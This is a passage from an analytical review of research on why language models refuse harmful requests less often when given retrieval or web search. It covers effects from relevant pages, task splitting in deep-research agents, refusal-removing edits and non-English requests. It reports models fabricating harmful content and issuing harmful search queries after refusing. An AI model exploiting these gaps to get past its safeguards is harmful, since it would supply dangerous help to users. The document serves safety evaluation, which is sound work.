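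The largest falls were in the bias scores, where 5 is the least stereotyped. Gemma 3's score on BBQ fell from 4.83 to 2.22 with Wikipedia retrieval. These results are harder to interpret than the others because it isn't always clear that a model should refuse. One of the shortened questions asks whether men or women are more likely to be secretaries, which has a factual answer. Yu and colleagues describe an agent that consults Wikipedia and emphasises that most victims of domestic violence are women. They accept that statistics support this but worry that it could reinforce a stereotype. An agent that reports such figures will refuse less, and some developers would consider that an improvement.

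### Are agents less safe than models with refusal removed?

Yu and colleagues go further in their abstract, claiming that agents built on safety-trained models often behave less safely than "uncensored" models without retrieval. If this held generally, giving a model a search tool would reduce its safety more than deliberately removing its refusals.

The table supports the claim for some models on the bias sets. Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 agents refused far fewer BBQ questions than their edited versions, and the intervals don't overlap. The same is true of one Mistral web agent. On AIR-Bench, Llama 3.2 agents also refused less, but the difference is within the margin of error, and Mistral agents refused less in some cases and more in others.

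On the two harm sets, no agent in the table refused less than the edited version of its model. Some came close, such as Mistral's AutoGen agent on SafeArena, which refused 47% of requests, compared with 46% for the edited version. None of Qwen2.5's agents came close. They refused at least 43% of requests, while the edited version refused between 6% and 16%.

Much of this variation comes from the edited models. The editing technique, called abliteration, removes an internal signal associated with refusal, and it seems to have worked well on Qwen2.5 but poorly on some of the others. The edited Mistral still refused 93% of BBQ questions, so an agent could refuse less often than that model and still refuse most questions. The phrase "less safe than an uncensored model" sounds alarming mainly because readers assume that an uncensored model never refuses.

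The same problem affects softer versions of the claim. One could measure how far retrieval moves a model towards its edited version:

share of refusal lost = (no retrieval − agent) / (no retrieval − refusal removed)

For the Agno web agents on XSTest, this measure is 87% for Gemma 3 and 46% for Qwen2.5, even though Gemma 3's refusal rate fell by only 20 percentage points and Qwen2.5's fell by 41. Gemma 3 looks worse on this measure because its edited version still refused 75% of the prompts.

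A supplementary test of Llama 3.2 gives the claim some support on harmful requests. The agent, using a search method that matches passages by meaning, refused 68% of XSTest prompts and 36% of SafeArena tasks, while the edited model refused 78% and 54%. But the agent's answers were not clearly more harmful. Its safety score was better on XSTest, 4.59 to 4.41, and slightly worse on SafeArena, 3.54 to 3.61. Yu and colleagues give no intervals for this test, so these small score differences are weak evidence.

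### Larger and newer models

Refusal seems to weaken less in larger models. Yu and colleagues compared Gemma models with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. On XSTest, the gap between the plain model and its Wikipedia agent shrank from 31 percentage points for the smallest model to 6 for the largest. On SafeArena, it shrank from 58 to 21. They emphasise that the gap never closed, but how quickly it narrowed is at least as important for judging much larger models.

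Other groups, using different questions and judges, also found that refusal weakens with retrieval. Zhan and colleagues tested plain models and search agents on StrongREJECT, a set of forbidden requests. The safest plain model gave harmful answers 1.9% of the time on its own and 11.2% of the time as a search agent, a rise similar to Llama-3-8B's. In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal and colleagues found that harmful compliance across eight open models rose from 28.7% without retrieval to 47.1% when the models fetched a relevant page. They counted any answer that scored at least 3 out of 5 for harmfulness as compliance, so their figures include partial help.

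The 2026 test in *RAG-Safety-Bench* comes closest to repeating the original Wikipedia study. All five models gave the most harmful answers when a passage contained the answer. The increases were sharpest on subjects such as explosives, drugs and chemical weapons, and the paper also reports a worrying increase on suicide and self-harm for Ministral-3-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Phi-4-14B was the safest model both with and without retrieval, followed by Llama-3.1-8B, which partly supports the earlier suggestion that the safest model without documents will also be the safest with them. But Qwen-2.5-7B was third safest from memory and the least safe when a passage contained the answer, so a developer who chose it based on a chat test would have been misled.

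The researchers counted an answer as harmful when at least two of three judge models rated it harmful. The judges agreed only moderately (kappas between 0.47 and 0.66), and each was stricter on different subjects. The exact rates therefore depend a good deal on the choice of judge, but the trends were much the same with each judge.

The best evidence on commercial models is a smaller experiment by Nawal and colleagues, which tested six systems using only pages that argued against the harmful behaviour. On a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, the average score rose by 0.07 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o4-mini, 0.09 for GPT-4, 0.22 for DeepSeek-V3, 0.39 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 0.61 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The open models' average rose by 0.45 on similar pages. Claude's small increase is consistent with its result in the Wikipedia study, and its average started at 1.00, the lowest possible score.

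These averages leave out requests for copyrighted text, on which four of the six systems scored much lower after reading the page. Nawal and colleagues excluded these requests because the pages discussed copyright enforcement rather than the work the user wanted. That is reasonable, but the claim that retrieval makes commercial models slightly less safe then holds only for the remaining categories.

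None of these studies includes a leading commercial model from 2026. Training has changed a great deal since 2024, and the Gemma results suggest that the gap narrows as models grow, so the old percentages are probably too high for the best current models, though we can only guess by how much. *RAG-Safety-Bench* left out commercial models because sending them these questions would break the providers' terms of service and could get the team banned. It invites researchers with internal access to run the test and publish the results.

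## Is the cause the documents or the way they are fetched?

Retrieval changes several things at once. It adds text that is usually on the same subject as the request and may contain the answer. It also makes the prompt longer, and an agent has to call a tool before it answers. Any of these changes could weaken refusal, and we would expect different results depending on which one is responsible.

| Explanation | What should raise harmful answers | What should make little difference |
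|---|---|---|
| Supply: the documents contain the answer | A page with the answer | A related page without it |
| Relevance: text on the subject makes the model more willing | Any page on the subject, even a warning | An unrelated page |
| Length: long prompts weaken refusal | Any long text | A short passage |
| Commitment: having fetched a page, the model finishes the task | Fetching a page in order to answer | Pasting in the same page |

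More than one of these could be true, and their importance could vary between models.

### Documents with and without the answer

*RAG-Safety-Bench* bears on the first three explanations. It gave documents straight to the model, so search quality couldn't affect the results. Claude wrote harmful questions that particular Wikipedia articles could answer, and the study tested 346 of them under four conditions: the model received no documents, the article with the answer, related articles without the answer, or unrelated articles. For a question about explosives, the related articles included one on blast walls, and the unrelated articles included one on arboretums. An automated check found that the answer articles held the full answer to 58% of the questions and part of the answer to the rest. No set of related articles directly answered its question.

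The table gives accuracy, the percentage of answers that conveyed the specific harmful information the question asked for. A high figure is therefore bad.

| Model | No documents | Article with the answer | Related articles | Unrelated articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7 | 74.9 | 8.7 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4 | 41.3 | 4.3 | 0.3 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0 | 90.7 | 18.8 | 0.9 |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4 | 41.0 | 12.7 | 3.2 |
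| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9 | 82.9 | 17.3 | 2.3 |

Supplying the answer made accurate harmful answers about three to six times as common, which is good evidence for the supply explanation. Rates of judged harm also peaked in this condition. They were lower than the accuracy figures, partly because the judges did not rate some accurate answers as harmful when they described historical events or were presented as educational.

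Accuracy is a poor test of the relevance explanation, though, because related articles might make a model more willing to answer without making it able to give the correct fact. The harm judgements are more useful because they also count other harmful content. On those, only Qwen did clearly worse with related articles than without documents. In one example, it refused a question about a chemical weapon when it had no documents. With related articles, it replied that they lacked the details but still offered general steps. With unrelated articles, it replied only that they lacked the details.

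The results with unrelated articles don't rule out length as a cause, even though those articles produced the fewest harmful answers from all five models. The prompt told the models to answer only from the documents, and articles about rivers contain nothing harmful to repeat. A model would look safe even if it had become more willing to answer. The unrelated articles could also be much shorter than the related ones. In one published example, the three unrelated articles totaled about 8,300 characters, compared with about 34,000 for the related ones.

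### Does length weaken refusal?

*LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested longer prompts more thoroughly. Its annotators gathered 1,543 web texts, averaging 5,424 words, and wrote a risky instruction for each. All 16 models gave fewer safe answers when the text was added to the instruction. GPT-4o's share of safe answers fell from 73.7% to 40.4%, and Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 74.2% to 13.4%.

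The scoring exaggerates these falls. To count as safe with a text, a model had to answer safely twice, once with the instruction before the text and once with it after. Without a text, it had to do so only once. If a model had a 74% chance of answering safely on each of two independent attempts, it would pass both about 55% of the time. The stricter rule could therefore explain some of GPT-4o's fall but only a small part of Llama's.

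These texts were both relevant and long, so Lu and colleagues ran further tests on GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 models to separate the two properties. At equal length, relevant text produced the fewest safe answers, while random words and text on another subject had about the same effect as each other. They then varied the length, adding the most relevant paragraphs first. GPT-4o became much less safe with the first 500 words and changed little after that, while the Llama models kept getting less safe as more was added. Relevance seems to matter much more than length for GPT-4o, and both seem to matter for the Llama models.

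Very long prompts affect refusals differently in different models. In the main comparison in *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave agents harmful multi-step tasks with up to 200,000 tokens (word fragments) of padding. With random padding, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to 40%. Grok 4 Fast's started at about 80% and fell to 10% according to the abstract, but only by half according to the results section. GPT-5's stayed high throughout. Grok also stopped completing harmless tasks at that length, so its lower refusal rate may be part of a general breakdown. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that some of the added refusals in other models were also unrelated to safety training.

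Ordinary retrieval involves far less text. An and colleagues found that a single Wikipedia paragraph could change a model's safety, although further paragraphs tended to make the model less safe. In the agents that Yu and colleagues tested, most of the drop in refusals also came with the first document. Length may add to the problem, but it can't be the main reason one paragraph has such an effect.

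### The same page, pasted or fetched

To test the commitment explanation, researchers have to keep the page the same and change only how it reaches the model. Nawal and colleagues did this in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, using their test framework, AgentREVEAL. They took 320 harmful requests from HarmBench, a widely used test set, and searched the web for pages about each one. GPT-4 rated every page from 1 to 5 for relevance to the request and for stance. A stance of 1 means that the page opposes or avoids what the request asks for, and 5 means that it provides it in full.

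HarmURLBench contains 1,405 real pages that scored at least 3 for relevance, with no more than one page per stance level for each request. Two people rated a sample of 300 without seeing GPT-4's scores, and the main rater agreed with GPT-4 fairly well (kappas of 0.72 for stance and 0.81 for relevance).

Eight open models then received each request alone or with a stored copy of the page. GPT-4o scored their answers from 1, a full refusal, to 5, full compliance.

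| How the page arrived | Mean harm score |
|---|---|
| No page | 1.80 |
| Pasted into the prompt | 2.47 |
| Fetched beforehand, in an earlier turn | 2.44 |
| Fetched in the same turn as the request | 2.66 |

Most of the increase came from the model having the page. Pasting it in raised the score by 0.67, more than three-quarters of the 0.86 rise in the worst condition. Fetching the page beforehand was no worse than pasting it, so tool use alone did not add harm. The remaining rise of about 0.2 appeared only when the model fetched the page after seeing the harmful request.

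Nawal and colleagues call this extra harm "commitment bias". They argue that once a model has acted on a request by fetching a page, it becomes less likely to refuse. Seven of the eight models scored higher when they fetched in the same turn than when they fetched beforehand; IBM's Granite was the exception. In the Qwen2.5 family, the gap shrank from 0.41 for the smallest model to 0.21 for the largest. The comparison with pasting was less consistent, and three models showed no significant difference. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, often produced another tool command instead of an answer in the same-turn condition, so its score there is hard to interpret.

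Fetching beforehand also gives the model an extra turn, which might help for reasons unrelated to commitment. The team checked this on six models, using the pages that gave the most help with the harmful request. Fetching beforehand lowered the score by 0.29. A harmless opening exchange, followed by the usual same-turn fetch, lowered it by 0.10, so the extra turn may explain about a third of the benefit. The page might also have lost influence as the conversation moved on. Small talk between the fetch and the request lowered the score by only another 0.11, though, and a second round made almost no difference.

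The order of the text could explain the rest just as well as commitment. When a model fetches in the same turn, the request comes first and a web page separates it from the answer. With a pasted page or an earlier fetch, the request comes after the page, immediately before the answer. Those last two conditions have nearly the same score, as expected if order is the cause. None of the team's checks separates order from commitment. Hadeliya and colleagues found that padding after a task hurt two agents' task performance more than padding before it, which makes an order effect plausible, but they did not make that comparison for refusal.

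Other results also suggest that commitment explains at most part of the drop in refusal. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal and colleagues found that 33.6% of the fetches models made for harmful requests came with a written refusal in the same turn, so making the call doesn't always commit a model to answering. Rodríguez and colleagues found that making a tool available, without an instruction in the prompt to call tools, accounted for 23–62% of the drop in refusal they measured.

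Six older commercial models gave mixed results in the AgentREVEAL test. With pages that opposed the behaviour, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers scored at least 3 on 11.7% of requests when it fetched the pages in the same turn and on 4.3% when it fetched them beforehand. Gemini 2.5 Flash's figures were 17.1% and 8.5%. Three other models showed small differences in the same direction, but DeepSeek-V3 did worse when it fetched beforehand, at 32.7% against 23.1%. If models generally tended to finish what they had started, we would not expect such a large reversal.

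### Pages that argue against the request

The stance ratings allow a more direct comparison of supply and relevance. Nawal and colleagues summarise their results for relevant pages with a formula:

ΔH = α + βB + γs

ΔH is the rise in the harm score compared with the request alone. B is 1 if the model fetches the page in the same turn as the request and 0 otherwise. The stance s runs from 0 for the most opposed pages to 1 for the most enabling. α is then the effect of a relevant page that opposes the request, β is the effect of fetching it in the same turn, and γ is the additional effect of an enabling page.

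The published averages give β = 2.66 − 2.44 = 0.22. With same-turn fetching, the most opposed pages averaged 2.25 and the most enabling 2.91, so γ = 0.66. If fetching has the same effect whatever the page's stance, α = 2.25 − 1.80 − 0.22 = 0.23. The stance term, γ, is the largest, which seems to favour supply as the cause.

But a straight line fits the stance results badly. The five average scores, from the most opposed pages to the most enabling, were 2.25, 2.73, 2.71, 2.71 and 2.91. Most of the rise came at the first step, from pages that oppose the request to pages that discuss the subject without providing what the request asks for. Scores were no higher for pages that provided a substantial part of it than for pages that only discussed the subject. If the documents mattered mainly because of the answers they held, the scores should have risen more steadily.

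Even the opposing pages raised the average. In one case, Llama-3.1-8B refused to rewrite part of an encyclopedia article to say that Ukraine had committed genocide in the Donbas. After fetching a fact-check that rejected the accusation, it wrote the passage and added references that the fact-check did not contain.

The team calls this the Safe Source Paradox and puts the average increase at 25%. That figure is the rise from 1.80 to 2.25 divided by 1.80, which means little on a scale where a complete refusal scores 1, not 0. The rise of 0.45 points is easier to interpret, but it may also be too high. For all four Qwen models, the difference between the published averages falls outside its own published 95% interval, which suggests the two analyses used different baselines. The midpoints of the eight intervals average only about 0.26. Five of the intervals exclude zero, so the effect is probably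 real in those models, but it isn't clear in Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B or the largest Qwen.

To find where the harmful content came from, the researchers examined cases in which a page opposing the request had made the answers of two Qwen models worse. Between 88% and 90% of the three-word sequences in the answers appeared nowhere in the page. The researchers also removed refusal from the same models and requested the same content without the page. In 21 of the 25 comparable cases, the original answer shared more of its vocabulary with this output than with the page. The sample is small, but the results suggest that the models supplied the harmful content from memory.

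A further test changed the wording of the pages. The two models' estimated probability of opening with a refusal was 83% and 92% without a page, and fell to 18% and 30% with the opposing page. It rose back to 65% and 81% when GPT-4o edited the page to replace the dangerous terms with neutral ones but keep the warnings. So the subject matter was lowering refusal, not the warnings. The test exaggerates the size of the effect because the team chose cases where the page had already done harm, and the measure counted even an opening "I" as a sign of refusal.

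Models that fetched an unrelated page in the same turn averaged 1.72, slightly below the 1.80 with no page. These pages covered other dangerous subjects, including malware for cash machines and an illegal drug, so a page apparently has to match the request to raise the average.

These models, too, may have had little to put in their answers because the prompt told them to rely on the page. Another of the team's tests avoids that problem: six models fetched an article about bicycles and then received the harmful request with no instruction to use the article. They averaged 1.74, compared with about 1.80 for the same models with no page. They were free to answer from memory, but neither the unrelated text nor the earlier tool call made them noticeably more compliant.

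Yu and colleagues improved their agent's search, and its answers did not become less safe. This doesn't necessarily contradict the relevance explanation. On a separate fact-checking dataset, the share of needed documents that appeared in the top five results rose from 16.8% to 49.7%, but that doesn't show that the pages became more relevant to the harmful requests. The poorer search may also have already found pages on the right subject, which could be enough to weaken refusal.

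### Why do related pages matter in one study and not the other?

In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, related articles without the answer clearly raised harm in only one of five models. AgentREVEAL seems to show a much more general effect. But for the three models that both studies tested, the results differ less than the averages do. The AgentREVEAL scores here are for pages that the model fetched in the same turn.

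| Model | AgentREVEAL: no page | AgentREVEAL: opposing page | AgentREVEAL: page that only discusses the subject | *RAG-Safety-Bench*: effect of related articles on harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.97 | 2.90 | 3.62 | Higher |
| Gemma-3-12B | 2.02 | 1.97 | 2.42 | About the same or lower |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.76 | 1.93 | 2.15 | About the same or lower |

Qwen2.5-7B became much less safe in both studies. Opposing pages had no clear effect on Gemma or Llama, which is also consistent with the other study. Half of the models in AgentREVEAL are from the Qwen2.5 family, and three of those four had the largest increases with opposing pages. The choice of models therefore explains much of the apparent disagreement between the studies.

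It doesn't explain all of it, because pages that only discussed the subject raised Gemma's and Llama's scores by about 0.4. These pages are probably the closest match to the related articles. Fetching may account for part of Gemma's increase, since the Wikipedia test pasted its articles in, and Gemma averaged 0.22 lower with pasted pages than with fetched ones. Llama's scores were about the same either way.

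The type of request is a more likely reason. The Wikipedia questions depended on particular facts, whereas HarmBench includes open-ended requests, such as writing misinformation, that a model can satisfy in many ways from what it already knows. Lu and colleagues found a similar difference with long texts, where models answered safely 46.3% of the time on question answering but less than 30% of the time when they had to generate, brainstorm, summarise or rewrite.

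Dividing requests into questions and writing tasks is too crude, however. In AgentREVEAL, the largest increase was for cybercrime, at 1.50 points, and the smallest outside copyright was for harassment, at 0.40. The increase may depend on whether the model needs a specific missing fact to complete the request. Requests for copyrighted text, a quarter of the total, already scored 3.14 without a page, because models often reproduced the text from memory, and 3.30 with one. Excluding these requests would raise the average increase from 0.86 points to roughly 1.1.

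Scoring also contributes. On the five-point scale, a cautious answer with some general information scores 2, so a model can raise its average without saying anything clearly harmful. Phi-4-mini's rise from 1.17 to 1.46 with opposing pages could come largely from such answers. The safe-or-unsafe labels in the Wikipedia study would miss many small changes. But small changes can't explain Qwen2.5-7B's scores of around 3.6.

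The prompts also differed. A model told to answer only from the documents can easily decline when the documents lack the answer, and AgentREVEAL's prompts had no such restriction. But An and colleagues gave models this kind of instruction and still found more unsafe answers after the models received safe documents. Letting the models also use their own knowledge barely changed the rate of unsafe answers. The restriction probably matters most for factual questions.

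The supply and relevance explanations therefore both remain plausible, and they probably apply to different requests. When a request depends on a fact the model doesn't have, the main danger is a page that contains it. When the model already knows enough, a page on the subject can by itself make it answer, at least in susceptible models such as the smaller Qwen2.5 ones. Length is at most a secondary cause for the amounts of text usually retrieved. Fetching in the same turn as the request does some further harm in most models, but commitment is only one possible reason.

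Instructions to retrieve and summarise, which Yu and colleagues suggest distract a model from safety, can't be the whole cause either. AgentREVEAL used the same instructions with unrelated pages, and the average harm score did not rise. The instructions might still make a relevant page more harmful. To find out, researchers would need to give the same models the same relevant page with and without the instruction to use it, and vary whether the request comes before or after the page.

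## What happens when the model writes its own searches?

In most of the tests so far, a person or a program chose the pages and the model only read them. A search agent chooses its own pages by writing queries, and it can write a harmful query before it responds to the user.

### The search loop

Zhan and colleagues set out the loop formally. At step t, the model works from this context:

C<sub>t</sub> = (I, x, r<sub>1…t−1</sub>, q<sub>1…t−1</sub>, D<sub>1…t−1</sub>)

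I stands for the agent's instructions and x for the user's request. The other terms are the reasoning, queries and retrieved passages from earlier steps. The model then writes either reasoning and a new query, (r<sub>t</sub>, q<sub>t</sub>), or its final answer. After a query, the retriever returns the passages D<sub>t</sub> and the loop repeats.

This loop doesn't require the model to decide whether to help before it searches. It could search for exactly what the user asked and then decline, and anyone who read only the answer would see an ordinary refusal.

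A harmful search query is dangerous mainly because it returns pages that closely match the forbidden request, and those pages are the most likely to weaken refusal. The query itself does little harm, since the user could type the same words into a search engine. On plain requests, Zhan and colleagues found that agents gave the fewest harmful answers when they didn't search and the most when at least one query was unsafe, with a correlation of 0.75. On adversarial prompts, the pattern weakened or partly reversed.

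The unsafe queries may not have caused the harmful answers, because a model that tends to comply with harmful requests will tend both to search and to answer. When the researchers blocked unsafe queries in one Qwen agent, its rate of harmful answers on StrongREJECT fell only from 36.3% to 31.1%, so most of the harm apparently didn't depend on those searches.

### Models trained to search

A developer can turn a model into a search agent with instructions alone or with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The main study of how this training affects refusals is *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Is Unsafe*, by Yang, Padarha and colleagues, which first appeared in October 2025. They trained Llama-3.2-3B and three Qwen2.5 models, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, on ordinary factual questions.

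A correct answer earned a reward of 1.0 in the right format and 0.8 in the wrong one. A wrong answer in the right format earned 0.3 if the retrieved passages contained the correct answer and 0.2 if they didn't. A wrong answer in the wrong format earned 0.1, and no answer earned nothing. The model therefore gained a little from a search that found the correct answer, even when it answered incorrectly, but it gained nothing for avoiding a harmful query. A separate penalty for drifting far from the original model may have helped preserve its refusals.

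The researchers then gave the models 299 harmful requests, each a single sentence. Prometheus, the judge that Yu and colleagues also used, gave three scores:

- **Refusal** measures how firmly the response declines.
- **Answer safety** measures how harmless the response is.
- **Search safety** measures, for each query, how unlikely it is to return harmful information.

The scores run from 0 to 100, where 100 is safest.

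| Model and search source | Refusal before training | Refusal after | Answer safety before | Answer safety after | Search safety after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, Wikipedia | 91.8 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 89.5 | 72.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, web | 95.8 | 91.1 | 95.0 | 91.0 | 64.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Wikipedia | 96.2 | 97.1 | 96.9 | 96.2 | 41.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, web | 98.8 | 97.2 | 97.2 | 96.2 | 37.5 |

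Search training barely changed refusal. The largest drop, 4.7 points for Qwen with web search, is about as large as the gap between the original Qwen's two scores. These refusals came from earlier fine-tuning. After the same search training, versions without that fine-tuning had refusal scores with Wikipedia of only 38.5 for Qwen and 31.0 for Llama.

The queries were much less safe than the answers. After training with web search, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen scored 94.5 for refusal but only 22.8 for search safety, and the largest Qwen scored 96.0 and 51.0. Yang and colleagues also report that 57.1% of Llama's web queries were harmful, which is 12 of 21 queries and affects at most 4% of the 299 requests. Llama made so few queries because it usually refused and stopped. Search safety is an average over queries, so a few harmful queries can give a model that rarely searches a very low score.

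Qwen more often followed a refusal with a search for something safer, such as how to prevent the abuse the user had asked about. But when asked about hacking a bank's website, it refused, offered to discuss how such sites are tested and improved, and then searched for common hacking techniques. Harmful queries are therefore a separate failure from harmful answers. The harmful query was usually the first one and closely repeated the request.

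The models' inherited refusals failed when a model began searching before it could decline. The team later tried to fix this by penalising harmful queries during training.

### Does search training make answers more harmful?

Zhan and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen in a similar way and got a worse result. The table shows the percentage of StrongREJECT requests that led to harmful answers. "Automatic retrieval" means a program searched once, using the user's request as the query.

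| Model | No search | Automatic retrieval | Search agent | Agent trained to search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 31.3 | 70.4 | 52.7 | 63.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.3 | 51.0 | 27.3 | 36.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.8 | 17.3 | 7.9 | – |
| Mistral-NeMo-Minitron-8B | 1.9 | 11.4 | 11.2 | – |

All three Qwen models were safer as agents than with automatic retrieval, probably because an agent can choose not to search. The 14-billion-parameter agent was no more harmful than the same model without search. So although writing its own queries gives a model a new way to cause harm, it also gives the model a chance to avoid it.

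The two groups' results for the 7-billion-parameter model conflict less than they seem to. Zhan and colleagues found a rise from 14.3% to 27.3%, but more than half of it came from running the model as an agent, before any search training. The groups also used different requests and judges, and summarised their results differently. With an average answer-safety score of 89.5, about one answer in ten could still be completely harmful.

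The results also depend on the training algorithm. The figures in the last column are for agents trained with an algorithm called PPO. When Zhan and colleagues used another, GRPO, the trained 7-billion-parameter agent gave harmful answers to 20.0% of the requests, fewer than the untrained agent. They conclude that training for usefulness alone makes agents more harmful, but their GRPO result doesn't support that as a general rule.

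### Splitting the work into roles and steps

A deep research agent plans an investigation, runs many searches and writes a long report. In *Deep Research Agents Bring Deeper Harm*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) mostly tested WebThinker, an open-source agent that gives a language model roles such as planner, web explorer and writing assistant. WebThinker divides the question into sections, writes sub-questions for each, searches and reads until it has enough material, then drafts and edits the report.

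The researchers sent the 313 StrongREJECT requests, unaltered, to seven models alone and to the same models running the agent. They measured non-refusal in two ways. The keyword score is the percentage of responses that contain no phrase from a list of typical refusals. The judge score is the percentage that another language model did not classify as refusals.

| Model | Keyword score: alone | Keyword score: agent | Judge score: alone | Judge score: agent |
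|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 7 | 49 | 0 | 42 |
| WebThinker-32B | 19 | 52 | 1 | 63 |
| Qwen3-32B | 10 | 55 | 1 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 2 | 73 | 1 | 43 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 16 | 77 | 1 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 | 87 | 0 | 32 |
| DeepResearcher-7B | 19 | 89 | 1 | 22 |

The two scores largely agree for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, but differ by 67 points for Qwen2.5-72B. Keywords can mislead in both directions. The list includes "I must", "I don't" and "harm reduction", which a long report could easily contain even if the model hasn't refused anything. A report with none of the listed phrases may still be harmless.

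The judge score is better in principle but also unreliable. Human readers counted 54% of the WebThinker reports as non-refusals, while the judge model counted 36%, and the correlation between their ratings was only 0.16. Every model refused less as an agent on both measures, so the direction of the change is clear, but its size is very uncertain.

Chen and colleagues also wanted to measure how dangerous the reports were, so they devised a score called DeepREJECT:

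score = R × W × (K + F) / 2

R is 1 if the agent gives a substantive response and 0 if it refuses. W is the danger of the request, up to 5. K is the value of the knowledge in the response, and F is how far the response fulfils the user's intent, both from 0 to 1. On this measure, QwQ-32B scored 0.01 alone and 2.31 as an agent. On StrongREJECT's own scoring method, which runs from 0 to 1, it scored 0.00 and 0.08. Chen and colleagues argue that StrongREJECT's method underrates detailed reports that never state a harmful aim.

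This is plausible, but DeepREJECT probably overrates some reports. K is higher for accurate and valuable knowledge whether or not it is harmful, so an excellent report on prevention could receive half the maximum score for its request. Human experts gave the agent's reports an average of 2.12, close to the automatic 2.31, but they used the same formula, so their scores would have the same flaw. The published 2.31 was also the highest of eight runs with different settings, which averaged 1.95.

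GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from 2026, scored 1.69 on DeepREJECT when run on its own, even though the judge considered all its responses refusals. Running it as an agent raised the score to 1.99 and the share of responses judged non-refusals from 0% to 10%. Most of the older models changed much more.

Splitting a task into steps may weaken refusal by hiding the task's purpose. Suppose a user asks for a deceptive email that will get people to reveal their bank details. One step might be to find out why people respond to urgent messages, and another to list the features of fraudulent emails. Someone designing a course on fraud prevention could ask for either. A model that handles one step at a time may have no reason to refuse, and by the time it writes the report, its task is to organise notes it already has.

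When Chen and colleagues gave QwQ-32B a similar request, it refused in about 200 words and offered safety advice, but the agent wrote a 1,042-line report on the techniques and psychology of such emails, with examples. Some of this material would also appear in staff training on fraud, so the difference in harm is smaller than the report's length suggests.

A further test supports the explanation about purpose. The non-refusal rate was 9.9% for the harmful questions alone and between 13% and 22% when a role description was added. It rose to between 51% and 76% when the model received tasks the agent had derived from those questions. Changing the task therefore had a much larger effect than adding a role such as "planner" or "writing assistant". Some of the derived tasks may have been harmless, and a model should answer those. The failure is that no step checks whether the combined answers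 are harmful.

Chen and colleagues also added the agent's features to QwQ-32B one at a time. The judged non-refusal rate was 7% for the model alone, 16% with a role description, 19% with web access as well, and 23% with long examples added to the prompt. The complete agent, which adds the full sequence of steps, reached 42%. The paper gives the starting figure as 0% elsewhere, so the role description may have had a larger effect, but the full sequence of steps still produced the largest increase.

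Removing web access from the complete agent left the judged non-refusal rate about the same but lowered the DeepREJECT score from 2.31 to 1.71. In this system, retrieval seems mainly to make reports more informative, while dividing the work seems to make the model less likely to refuse to write them. Measurements inside the model also suggest that, in the writing role, it can recognize the material as harmful without refusing.

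### Requests in other languages

The language of a request also affects whether a model looks for harmful material. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, October 2026) tested this with ten models and 296 harmful requests. In the main test, the user supplied the address of a page with the requested material, and the model decided whether to fetch it. The researchers translated the request into Chinese, Hindi, Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole but kept the page in English.

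On average, models fetched the page for 46.9% of the English requests and 67.4% of the translated ones. The last three columns of the table give the percentage of harmful answers among cases where the model fetched the page. "Other four" means Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole, which have much less text on the web.

| Models | Fetched: English | Fetched: Chinese and Hindi | Fetched: other four | Harmful after fetching: English | Harmful after fetching: Chinese and Hindi | Harmful after fetching: other four |
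|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four open models, 3–14 billion parameters | 61.7 | 75.6 | 92.1 | 64.3 | 58.4 | 52.7 |
| Two open models, 27–31 billion | 33.1 | 41.0 | 39.9 | 56.0 | 64.2 | 62.8 |
| Four commercial models | 39.1 | 43.7 | 70.9 | 46.5 | 67.2 | 60.7 |

Nawal and colleagues also tested the commercial models (GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) with an instruction to consult the web but no web address, so the models had to write their own. This is closer to how a real search agent works. The models made at least one call for 14.9% of the English requests and for between 23.9% and 57.9% in each of the other languages. In every language, most of the calls were attempts at the harmful task. Nearly all the English calls were for copyrighted text, and without those requests the English rate was 1.6%.

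The commercial models fetched pages for about 95% of harmless requests in both English and Igbo, but their rate for harmful requests rose from 39.1% in English to 73.3% in Igbo. This suggests they were worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones in Igbo, rather than simply using tools more often in an unfamiliar language. Poor translation, which could have made harmful requests look innocent, explains only a small part of the increase. When the researchers kept only the Igbo translations that three judge models accepted, the average increase across all ten models fell from 27.5 to 23.3 percentage points.

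After fetching a page, the commercial models gave harmful answers more often in the other languages than in English. Among requests for which the same model had also fetched the page in English, the share of harmful answers rose from 45.2% in English to between 66.0% and 83.9% in the other languages, so the increase wasn't just due to the models fetching pages for different requests.

The smaller open models gave fewer harmful answers after fetching, mostly because they couldn't do the task. In a separate test, they correctly summarised the aim of 99.2% of the English requests but only 10.0% to 48.4% of those in the four languages with less web text. In those languages, unusable answers rose from an estimated 8.2% of responses to 22.0%, while genuine refusals stayed near 25%.

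Translating only the page had little effect on harm. Most models still answered in English, so the researchers also required answers in the page's language. Among requests where the commercial models fetched the page both with and without this requirement, the share of harmful answers rose from 50.3% without it to 57.4% with it. The increase was 12.3 points for Chinese and Hindi, but 1.4 points for Igbo and Swahili, which is within the margin of error. The language of the answer may therefore affect harm more than the language of the page.

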